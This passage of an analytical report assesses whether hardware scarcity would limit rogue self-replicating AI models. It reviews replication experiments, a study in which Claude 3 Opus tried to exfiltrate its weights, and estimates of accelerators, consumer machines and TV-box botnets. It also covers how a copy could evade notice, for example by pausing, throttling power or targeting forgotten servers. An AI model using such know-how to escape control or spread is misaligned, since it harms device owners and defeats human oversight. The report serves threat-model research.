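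The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about models of October 2026. The gap between starting copies and adapting to an adversary is more informative. Some agents were also wasteful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, expanded beyond three instances in 80% of runs, which would quickly use up the money of a copy that had to pay for its own machines. The experiment doesn't cover the transfer of weights. The logged commands start a program labelled as running in API mode, which suggests that the new instances called a model hosted elsewhere.

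*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale of persistence from 0 to 5. An agent reaches level 2, the highest level tested, by scheduling a program to relaunch itself at intervals. Eight models passed 26 of 40 tasks in total, including simpler ones such as copying a file. Raizada and colleagues regard acquiring computing, and the money to buy it, as central to persistence beyond level 2 or 3, but they did not test it because it is complex to simulate. No study described here had an agent earn the money for its own computing and keep running for even a week.

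### Does the floor require a large model?

Small models have improved quickly, which supports the expectation that they will become capable enough to keep themselves running. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 at 33% and did much better than Opus 4 and GPT-5, leading closed models of 2025. From one version of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to the next, the share of runs in which the agent took control of the server rose from 36% to 81%, and working copies rose from 0 of 25 to 4 of 31. The increase in working copies could easily be chance, but the increase in server takeovers is too large for that.

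Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and didn't fine-tune any model for replication. A specialised harness or fine-tuning might let a smaller model do the same work, so the minimum model size could fall without any new model. Among the three stronger models that ran on one or two data-centre GPUs, the 27B model scored above the 122B one, so their scores didn't follow total size. That comparison is weak because the samples are small, the two models used different harnesses, and the 27B model uses all its parameters for every token while the larger one uses only about 10 billion.

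The comparison with last year's closed models needs similar caution. Opus 4 and GPT-5 had to install 119 GB of weights across two GPUs, whereas Qwen3.6-27B installed at most 54 GB on one. The closed models also did the whole job in a single session, while the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a gaming card, was clearly worse at breaking in than GPT-5, which was released nine months before the study. It logged in to the server in 28 of 48 runs, compared with 45 of 47 for GPT-5.

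Open models also seem to have more trouble with long tasks. AISI suggests this as one explanation for why the best open models trail the best closed ones by four months on one general index, but by up to eight months on the tests of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Keeping itself running is an especially long task for a model. These figures are also for the leading open models, many of which are too large to run on a gaming card.

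Surviving for months may also require much more reliability than copying does. Suppose a copy faces one serious problem a week, such as a blocked payment, a failed update or a suspicious administrator. If it has a 99% chance of surviving each problem, it has a 77% chance of lasting 26 weeks. With a 95% chance per problem, that falls to 26%, and with a 90% chance, to 6%. Handling such problems takes judgement about people and institutions, which none of the copying experiments tested.

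A population of copies might keep running even if the model is too unreliable for any single copy to last. A copy with a 90% chance of surviving each week lasts ten weeks on average, and if it creates one lasting successor in that time, the number of copies holds steady. This lowers the capability required but increases the demand for machines, because every lost copy needs a replacement host. The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of the same model share weaknesses, so one software patch or change in a hosting company's rules could remove many at once.

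A model with 14 billion parameters has copied itself onto a machine supplied to it, and one with 27 billion has also broken into a weakly defended machine. Premise 1 is therefore false if it refers to copying. If it refers to a model keeping itself running, it is so far neither proved nor refuted, because nobody has shown a model of any size doing so for months without help.

### Open and closed weights

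Opus 4.6, the most capable agent in these experiments, can't copy itself without its own weights. It succeeded in installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 81% of runs, while Qwen succeeded in installing a copy of itself in 19%. At those rates, ten attempts by Opus would yield about eight copies of Qwen, and one attempt by each copy would yield one or two more in total.

A closed model might try to train a smaller successor on its own output instead of stealing its weights. This technique, called distillation, takes computing power, and the successor would probably be less capable. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, after researchers had fine-tuned it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the control condition. These controlled trials measured the model's willingness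 to copy out its weights more than its ability to defeat a company's security.

For closed models, security at the developer may prevent rogue copies well before the price of hardware matters. An open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle, and its safety training is also easier to get around. The Qwen models sometimes complied when the researchers presented the break-in as a security contest, and anyone with the weights can remove refusals by further training. An open-weight model still needs the skill to keep itself running and access to machines that can hold it.

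## Where a copy could run: data centres, gaming cards and unified-memory computers

Premise 2 of the hardware objection is that large models need scarce, monitored hardware. Whether this is true depends on the model. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights take up 372 GB, so it can run only on data-centre servers and a few very expensive desktop computers. Qwen3.6-27B, which broke into weakly defended test servers and copied itself in a third of its runs, takes up 13.5 GB and fits on a gaming card. Counting the machines in each class gives a rough idea of how much scarcity limits each model.

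### How many accelerators exist

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them from Nvidia. Because the chips differ widely in performance, Epoch also counts them in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the average chip sold was about as powerful as an H100.

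Some of these chips had been sold but not yet installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. About 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025, so the total a year later should have been about 31 million. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Google's own chips are a growing part of these sales. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026,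 twice as many as in the second.

The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are estimates, since chip companies rarely publish unit sales. For most of them, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The database doesn't subtract worn-out chips, though they make little difference in a stock growing this fast. It also leaves out gaming cards.

The world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than its stock of H100-equivalents. It grew 4.6-fold in the same year by Li's other measure, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a long text already in its cache, as an agent's requests usually do. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes 262,000 tokens of cached text and about 1,000 new tokens per request. One GB300, a recent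 Nvidia chip, serves eight times as many such requests as an H200, mostly because of its memory and its faster links to other chips. In a check with the Kimi K3 model, however, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput.

A rogue instance that took over one of the newest servers could thus run many more copies than would be expected from the server's H100-equivalents. In mid-2026, Nvidia's newest chip families, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, supplied about 73% of the world's capacity by this index but only half of its peak arithmetic.

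### Who owns the accelerators and who watches them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

This concentration supports the claim that people watch the hardware, because a handful of security departments could search most of the world's accelerators. But the owner of a chip often doesn't run the software on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. A cloud customer usually sets up and secures its own server. If the customer leaves a password exposed, an intruder can get in however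 well the cloud company protects the building and network. Concentrated ownership therefore helps more with switching off a rogue instance that someone has found than with preventing the break-in.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, these five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million in operation. The rest ran smaller companies' models, image generators, biological research and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social networks. Some users of this remaining computing power are large and careful, but security practices probably vary much more among them than among the five developers,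 whose models are their most valuable property.

Outside the five big owners there were about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies hold part of this, and governments know little about how much computing power China has. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that about 2.8 million H100-equivalents are available to China in total. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because of smuggling and because nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much capacity Chinese customers rent abroad. ChinaTalk wants the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers.

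The owner of a chip that governments have lost track of paid tens of thousands of dollars for it and would probably notice if it stopped running their work. Losing track of chips matters more once a rogue copy has been discovered, because the owner of smuggled accelerators has a good reason not to report a break-in to the American authorities, and a worldwide search for rogue instances would miss machines that aren't on any list.

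High demand makes accelerators harder to use unnoticed. Demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Few operators leave an expensive chip idle in such a market, so a copy would usually have to take capacity from a paying job. Older chips may be easier targets. Leading chips since Nvidia's V100 were last used to train a frontier model a median of 3.9 years after release, and many stay in service with other users after that. The A100 came out in 2020, and a single 80 GB card can hold Qwen3.6-27B at full 16-bit precision.

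### A share of the chips or a number of copies

People who debate rogue replication online disagree about what these totals imply. One side argues that the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the GPU supply. On this view, it may be hard to stop the copies from stealing money, but it is easier to stop them from spending it on computing, and a larger population of copies leaves more traces. GPUs would also become harder for the copies to get over time, as manufacturers and governments handle each new generation of chips more carefully.

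The other side answers that copies don't need most of the supply. One such reply concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain develops a model called Agent-2. A reader had objected that such an expensive model could copy itself to only a few servers, whose administrators would notice. The reply was that OpenBrain could run about a million copies on roughly 15% of the world's AI computing power, so one copy needs only about a ten-millionth of the total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the total will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, which puts a ten-millionth at between one and ten H100s. Many companies, universities and even hobbyists have a machine of that size, and Agent-2 could limit itself to the least secure 0.1% of them in the hope of never being caught.

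The division in this reply mistakenly ignores batching. Many of OpenBrain's copies would run on one set of weights, so the average copy's share of the hardware is much smaller than the smallest machine that can run a single copy. For example, a server with eight B200 accelerators can run 100 agents on GLM-5.2. Each agent's share is about a twelfth of an accelerator, which is too little to hold the weights. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the weights alone would take up 5 TB at 4 bits, so a lone copy would need at least eight servers with eight H100s each, connected by a fast network. At Epoch's price of $34,000 per H100, the chips in such a cluster cost about $2.2 million, and very few hobbyists own one.

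The reply works better for models the size of GLM-5.2. About 10 million of the chips sold by late 2025 were Nvidia's, enough to fill 1.25 million eight-chip servers. This is only a rough guide, because some of these chips have too little memory and others sit in larger systems. The least secure 0.1% would be 1,250 servers. A server with eight H100s has room for nearly 30 agents that each have 100,000 tokens of text in use, and a B200 server has room for 100, so these 1,250 servers could host between 35,000 and 125,000 agents.

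Both sides can therefore be right. Those 1,250 servers contain 10,000 accelerators, or 0.05% of all the AI chips sold by then. If they were H100s, OpenAI alone had about 170 times as much computing power. The first argument supports the relative version of the objection, in which rogue copies exist but legitimate systems outclass them. The second undermines the claim that scarce hardware means few copies, at least if copies can find and enter the weak servers. Air and colleagues thought that finding them was probably the main bottleneck. If a rogue model found and entered one server in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, it would have only about a dozen servers.

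People also disagree about how closely accelerator sales and rentals are monitored. Those who doubt that rogue AIs could be locked out completely point out that people can buy gaming cards in ordinary shops and rent data-centre servers with minimal identity checks. One participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each without showing any identification. Stricter rules in the United States and allied countries would help only if other countries adopted them too. These sceptics concede that the world could probably keep rogue AIs small, but they doubt that it could get rid of them all.

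### What a gaming card could run in 2025

Gaming cards weaken premise 2 more directly, because millions of people own one and no security department monitors them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, then available for under $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch calculated the largest model that fits on a card by adding up the memory needed for 4-bit weights, a cache for 8,000 tokens of text, and other software (about 2 GB). The 4-bit weights take up 0.54 bytes per parameter on average, including scaling factors. The limit came to about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Epoch then took the best open models below the limit at each date and fitted a straight line to their scores over time. It fitted a second line to the scores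 of the best models of any kind and measured the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

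The data behind the trend include some close matches. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond but could run only in a data centre. Seven months later, in July 2025, LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% and could be run by anyone with the right gaming card.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Consistent with this, the lag was longest on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions and developers can't prepare for a fixed list. But users vote for the answer they prefer, which may not be the correct one, so the longer lag may have other causes. Small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

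The 8,000-token limit matters more for a rogue instance, because an agent's text quickly grows much longer. Epoch notes that with 20,000 tokens the cache would need about 15 GB instead of 6.6 GB. That would leave room on the RTX 5090 for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Newer model designs need less cache. Epoch's assumptions imply nearly 900 kilobytes per token, whereas Qwen3.5-9B needs about 33 kilobytes, though it is a smaller model.

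### The gap with the models of 2026

The August 2025 finding is less useful now because frontier models have since improved, and because question-and-answer tests are weak evidence of whether a model can carry out hundreds of commands in a row. More recent comparisons cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch reported in June 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025.

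An open model that fits on a gaming card can't be better than the best open model, so the lag for such models must be at least four months on the same measure. It is probably much longer, because many of the leading open models are far too large for a card. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag of the best open models at up to eight months on METR's tests of long tasks, so the same reasoning gives a lower limit of about eight months for a card on those tests.

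Palisade's experiments directly compare models on the kind of work a rogue instance would have to do. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the strongest single-card models Palisade tested in 2026, took control of the target server far less reliably than Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. A model running on a gaming card was therefore still more than about a year behind at breaking in. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Opus 4 at installing and starting the copy, but its version of that step was easier. These results suggest that single-card models lag by a year or more on agentic work, and that the gap depends heavily on the task.

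A constant lag would only delay gaming cards in reaching the capability floor, because the floor is a fixed level of skill. If cards are 15 months behind the best closed models, a card can run a sufficiently capable model 15 months after those models reach the floor. The lag determines how much warning defenders get. While it lasts, it also supports the relative version of the objection, because a copy on a card would face defenders with models a year newer.

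### Why unified-memory computers hold larger models

In most computers with a gaming card, the card has its own small, fast memory and the processor has a larger, slower one. In unified-memory computers, the processor and graphics chip share a single pool. Examples include Apple's Macs, laptops and small desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip, and Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop.

The difference in capacity comes from the type of memory. A gaming card uses memory chips designed for speed. The RTX 5090 connects to them through 512 data lines that each carry 28 gigabits a second, for a total of 1,792 GB a second. Only a limited number of these chips fit around the processor, and each holds little, so the card has 32 GB. Unified-memory computers use the kind of memory found in phones and thin laptops, which holds more data per line but transfers it more slowly. AMD's chip has 256 lines at 8 gigabits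 a second, for a total of 256 GB a second, and supports up to 128 GB. It therefore has up to eight times as much memory per line as the RTX 5090, but each line runs at less than a third of the speed.

The table compares five machines. Prices are from launch or the year given. The largest model is the biggest that would fit at 4 bits, using Epoch's limits for the two cards and leaving a fifth of the memory free on the other machines. The last two columns give the upper limit on a single copy's speed, in tokens per second.

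| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Price | Largest model | Dense 27B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 card | 24 GB | 1.0 TB | $1,599 (2022) | 28 billion | 75 | does not fit |
| RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | 1.8 TB | under $2,500 (2025) | 40 billion | 130 | does not fit |
| Framework Desktop (AMD) | 128 GB | 0.26 TB | $1,999 (2025) | 190 billion | 19 | 51 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 0.27 TB | $3,999 (2025) | 190 billion | 20 | 55 |
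| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB | $9,499 (2025, previous version) | 760 billion | 89 | 240 |

The card prices exclude the rest of the computer. On a dense model that fits on all five machines, the AMD and Nvidia boxes are six or seven times slower than the RTX 5090. Their memory is useful mainly for mixture-of-experts models, which read only a small part of their weights for each token. An RTX 5090 can read its entire memory 56 times a second, while the three unified-memory computers can read theirs only two or three times. A dense model that filled most of a unified-memory computer's memory would therefore generate only two or three tokens a second, slower than most people read.

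The last column is the most relevant to the objection. Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100s, which alone would cost about $68,000 at Epoch's price. The model copied itself in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. At 4 bits, its weights take up about 61 GB, so it fits on a desktop computer that cost $2,000 to $4,000 at launch. Palisade didn't test the 4-bit version, which may be slightly less reliable.

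Unified-memory computers are also slower at reading text the model hasn't processed before, because that depends on arithmetic and most of them do fewer operations per second than a large gaming card. A dense 27B model needs about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations to read 100,000 tokens. A card that managed 200 trillion useful operations a second would take 27 seconds, and a computer that managed 20 trillion would take four and a half minutes. An agent has this delay mainly when it starts or loses its cache.

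Some models don't need a graphics chip. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which copied itself in 4 of 31 runs, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Its weights take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits, so they fit in an ordinary desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. A memory bandwidth of 80 GB a second would limit the copy to generating 53 tokens a second. If the processor managed one trillion useful operations a second, the copy would need ten minutes to process 100,000 tokens of input, so it would be slow to start and slow to read long files.

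### How many people own such a machine

No count of these computers is as careful as Epoch's count of accelerators, so any estimate is rough. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, reported 132 million monthly users for 2021. If a similar number of gaming computers are in use today and 1% to 4% of them have a card with at least 24 GB of memory, there are 1.3 to 5.3 million such cards.

Apple said in 2018 that about 100 million Macs were in use. A Mac needs roughly 32 GB of memory to give a model 24 GB, since the operating system and other programs share the same memory. If 3% to 10% of Macs have that much, they add another 3 to 10 million machines. AMD and Nvidia's unified-memory computers only came out in 2025 and probably add few so far.

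An estimated 4 to 15 million computers in total could run a model like Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits. The percentages behind this estimate are assumptions and could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also leaves out professional workstations and cards in small companies. Including ordinary computers that could run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B slowly would raise the total a great deal. If a third of those gaming computers have 32 GB of ordinary memory, about 44 million of them could run that model.

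Even the low end of the estimate exceeds the 2.5 million eight-chip servers that all 20 million AI chips would fill. Suitable machines aren't scarce for a 27B model, so the scarcity claim in premise 2 fails. The claim largely holds for GLM-5.2 outside data centres. Only the most expensive Macs have enough memory to run that model on their own, and probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people paid over $9,000 for a computer with 512 GB of memory.

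However, home computers are harder to reach than servers. A web server accepts connections from strangers, and Palisade's agents got in through such connections. A home computer is normally behind a router that rejects unexpected connections, so a rogue instance would have to trick the owner into installing something or get in through other software. Many home computers are also off at night, and their upload speeds are low. The number of machines with enough memory is therefore an upper limit on the number of hosts, and the true number could be far smaller.

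### The memory shortage

Demand from AI has made the memory that computers need to run large models harder to get. Each AI chip is packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which is its most expensive component. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it, and they also supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles. Epoch says demand from AI chips drove up prices across all of these industries in 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry.

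Higher memory prices affect unified-memory computers most because memory is the reason to buy one. Every extra dollar per gigabyte adds $32 to the cost of making an RTX 5090, $128 to a DGX Spark and $512 to the largest Mac Studio. An increase of $5 per gigabyte would add $640 to a 128 GB machine, about a third of the Framework Desktop's launch price. Manufacturers can respond by raising prices, delaying the versions with the most memory or selling computers with less of it, and any of these would slow the growth in the number of capable machines. The launch prices in the table above are therefore probably lower than what a buyer would pay in late 2026.

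The memory shortage matters mainly to a copy that has to buy its own hardware. A copy could instead break into some of the millions of suitable computers already in homes and offices. Owners may even keep their old machines longer when new ones are expensive.

### What an owner would notice

An RTX 5090 running a model around the clock at full load would raise an average American household's electricity use by about 45%. The card is rated at 575 watts, and an average home uses about 1,270 watts, based on Epoch's comparison of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts to the consumption of 1.5 million American homes. All of the card's power would end up as heat in the room, and its fans would be audible. A DGX Spark, which has a 240-watt power supply, would raise electricity use by at most 19% and make much less noise.

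A copy could reduce these signs by running for only part of each hour, lowering the card's power limit or pausing whenever the owner uses the computer. If the owner used the computer for four hours a day, a copy that paused would lose a sixth of its working time. The card would also usually draw less than its rated power, because generating text for a single copy leaves many of the chip's arithmetic units idle while they wait for data from memory.

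In many homes, a slow computer would reveal the copy sooner than the electricity bill would. A 27B model at 4 bits and its cache could occupy more than half of an RTX 5090's memory, and a demanding game started while the model was loaded would stutter or fail to load. On a unified-memory computer, the model and every open program draw on the same memory. People put up with slow computers for a long time, however, and many would blame an update or an old hard disk. Anyone who looked for the cause would see a program using many gigabytes of memory, unless the copy had hidden its process from the operating system's tools.

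In data centres, electricity is a weaker clue. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and overheads roughly double that, so a server with eight chips uses about 16 kilowatts. This would stand out in a university's server room but not in a building with tens of thousands of chips. The customer's bill might not change either, because cloud companies usually charge for a rented server by the hour, whether it is busy or idle. The clearest sign would be a job that ran more slowly than expected or failed because the chip's memory was full. Engineers who pay for expensive machines tend to investigate such problems within days. A copy would be safest on a server that somebody had rented and forgotten, but the high rental prices of 2026 give companies a strong incentive to find and cancel such rentals.

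## Phones, TV boxes and other cheap devices

A computer that can hold a 27B model usually costs well over a thousand dollars, and its owner tends to use it every day. TV boxes, smart appliances and phones are cheaper and much more common, and many have poor security. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested whether such devices could host a rogue instance. They conclude that small models may be able to replicate on household devices within months, though perhaps slowly, with a doubling time of days.

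Other researchers had already shown an AI agent spreading like a worm across a cluster of GPUs. Zhou and Freeman asked whether such a worm needs expensive accelerators. They tested the parts of the process in separate experiments. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed that none of these experiments showed an AI system spreading by itself across real household devices.

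### A 26B model on fifteen TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman tested how large a model cheap hardware can run by splitting Gemma 4 26B A4B across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. The researchers split and installed the model themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI agent could do the same.

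Press reports differ on how much memory the boxes have. Tom's Hardware says 4 GB each, which it calls a luxury for such cheap devices, while Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives a range of 1 to 4 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, each box would hold about 0.84 GB of the weights, which should fit on a 2 GB box with a light operating system.

At 0.39 tokens a second, each token takes about 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box. If the weights are stored at 4 bits each, a box reads roughly 130 MB of them in that time, or less than 1 GB a second. Even a TV box's memory is normally several times faster than that, so the delay probably comes mostly from weak processors, software overhead and passing data between boxes.

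The short delays of a local network may have helped the measured speed less than Tom's Hardware suggests. If the boxes were in different homes and each of the 15 handovers took an extra 20 milliseconds, the speed would drop only to 0.35 tokens a second. With an extra 100 milliseconds per handover, which is plausible if home routers force the boxes to communicate through a relay, it would drop to 0.25.

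The boxes are poor value for anyone who has to buy hardware. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running the same model at 8 bits on an old storage server with two ordinary processors and no GPU. The server cost less than $300 and generates about 5.2 tokens a second, 13 times as fast as the 15 boxes, which cost $825 in total. A rogue instance would use TV boxes only because millions are already plugged in, badly secured and rarely checked.

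### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

After breaking into a device, a weight-based copy needs an inference program that works with the device's chip, operating system and drivers. Zhou and Freeman tested whether Qwen3.5-9B could set one up on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The nine included Nvidia's Jetson Nano boards, Apple computers, Xeon servers, Google's TPU AI chip, AMD's MI300X accelerator and a PC with an RTX 4090.

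A conventional worm follows instructions that its programmer wrote for particular devices. An agent can read an error message and try something else, which could let it use devices nobody had prepared it for. However, the agent in this test was installing Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, rather than a copy of itself. Several of the hardware types are also made for data centres, so the results on them are weak evidence about household devices.

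Individual attempts failed more often than "eight of nine" suggests. Centrum.cz reports that the 9B model succeeded in 45% of attempts, rising to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next. A successful installation takes 2.2 attempts on average at 45%, compared with 1.2 at 84%. The notes record what worked and what went wrong, so later copies can do better even though the weights stay the same.

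In Palisade's experiments, by contrast, success rates fell from one generation to the next. Notes probably help most when the next device resembles the last one, as it often would among TV boxes, but they could also pass on mistakes.

### Spreading through an emulated network

Zhou and Freeman tested the full replication sequence on eight Google Cloud nodes running emulators, programs that imitate Android devices. The emulated devices accepted commands through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), which developers use to control a device from another computer. The researchers had left ADB open, with no authentication. They started an agent on the network, and it had to move from node to node, transfer files and start an inference server on each.

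The agent using GLM-5.2 reached all eight nodes in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence on its own. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that none did so usefully.

GLM-5.2 was too large for the emulated nodes, so it did not copy itself in this experiment. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each node. The agent therefore depended on outside inference, much as an API-based copy does. Switching off that server would probably have ended the spread, since even models newer than Llama 3.1 8B could not complete the sequence.

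The missing authentication also made the task easier, so Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success. How realistic this condition is depends on the device. According to Centrum.cz, the owner of a standard Android device must first turn on ADB in the developer settings and, since version 4.2.2, also confirm a connection. These safeguards would stop the agent on most phones. But some off-brand TV boxes ship with ADB open, and Kimwolf, a large botnet that security researchers documented in early 2026, exploited devices of this kind. An intruder who gets past the home router may be able to connect to those boxes without authentication, as in the experiment.

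### The gap between the floor and the ceiling

According to Zhou and Freeman, models with up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 can combine the steps but doesn't fit on the devices. A model capable of this task therefore still needs more memory than cheap devices have.

A TV box with 4 GB of memory might have 3 GB free. At Epoch's average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit models, it could hold a model with about 5.6 billion parameters, or fewer if the cache needs much room. Connecting 15 boxes raised the limit to at least 26 billion parameters. GLM-5.2's weights take up 372 GB at 4 bits, about 30 times as much as Gemma's.

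Together, 124 boxes with 3 GB free on each could hold GLM-5.2. But its layers average 4.8 GB, more than a box's total memory, so the boxes would also have to split individual layers and exchange results more often. Generating a token with GLM-5.2 requires reading about ten times as many bytes as with Gemma. At the pace of the 15 boxes, each token would take about 27 seconds before the extra network delays, and 100,000 tokens would take a month. The absolute version of the hardware objection therefore holds for TV boxes at present, because no model known to complete the sequence can run on them at a usable speed.

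One model with 744 billion parameters succeeded in the experiment and the smaller open models failed, but this doesn't show that replication requires a model that large. In Palisade's experiments a 27B model copied itself, though onto servers with data-centre GPUs and with only one target per run. The minimum depends on how much work the target requires. A standard GPU server with familiar software probably requires less than an obscure TV box, so a model can be capable enough to copy itself to the server but not to the TV box. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close the gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

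### Many copies, little computing power

The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them Android TV boxes. (Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports more than 1.8 million Android devices for 2025.) It used conventional malware and did not run a language model on any of the devices.

Zhou and Freeman calculated that a botnet of two million boxes could run about 133,000 instances of Gemma 4 26B A4B, with 15 boxes per instance. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the instances would generate 52,000 tokens a second in total. (华尔街见闻 gives a total of 80,000, which doesn't match the measured speed.) The researchers estimate that this output equals that of at most about 40 H100s, which works out at 1,300 tokens a second per H100.

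That rate is modest for an H100. Its memory bandwidth is about 3,350 GB a second, so a single copy of Gemma at 4 bits could reach at most about 1,760 tokens a second. With 100 requests in a batch and half a gigabyte of cache for each, the limit would be around 5,400 tokens a second. At that rate, the whole botnet would match only ten H100s.

The estimate could also be too low. When a chain of 15 boxes processes one text at a time, 14 of them are idle at any moment. If 0.39 tokens a second is the speed for a single text, and the boxes have enough memory for more caches, the chain could process 15 texts at once and produce up to 15 times as many tokens per second. The botnet would then be equivalent to up to 600 H100s by the researchers' measure, still far less than the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

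A population of 133,000 copies would clearly contradict premise 4 of the hardware objection, that copies would be few, but it would be much weaker evidence against premise 5, that they could do little. At the measured speed, each copy would need three days to write 100,000 tokens. GLM-5.2 on one 512 GB Mac Studio could write up to 5 million tokens a day, as much as about 150 of these copies running on 2,300 boxes. Three servers with eight B200 accelerators each could match the output of all two million boxes while running GLM-5.2, a much more capable model.

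The botnet could still do work that divides into small independent pieces and has no deadline. It could write 4.5 billion tokens a day, enough for ten million scam messages of 450 tokens each. It would be of little use for a break-in where a defender responds within minutes, because an instance needs 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens.

Hijacked devices can also do harm without running a model, as Mirai's did. Kimwolf's boxes already relay other people's traffic without the box owners' knowledge, and this can hide where the traffic comes from.

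According to Cybernews, Zhou and Freeman describe one possible form of rogue replication as a slow, distributed "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, but also mention a powerful model that quickly breaks into data centres and one that defrauds people to obtain computing credits. They don't claim to know which form rogue replication would take.

### Set-up time, losses and growth

Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new host, and Gemma 4 26B A4B would need 71 to 150 hours. Gemma's range corresponds to about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens at 0.39 tokens a second. Findley's old server could generate that many in 5 to 11 hours, so a copy that found even slightly better machines would spread much faster.

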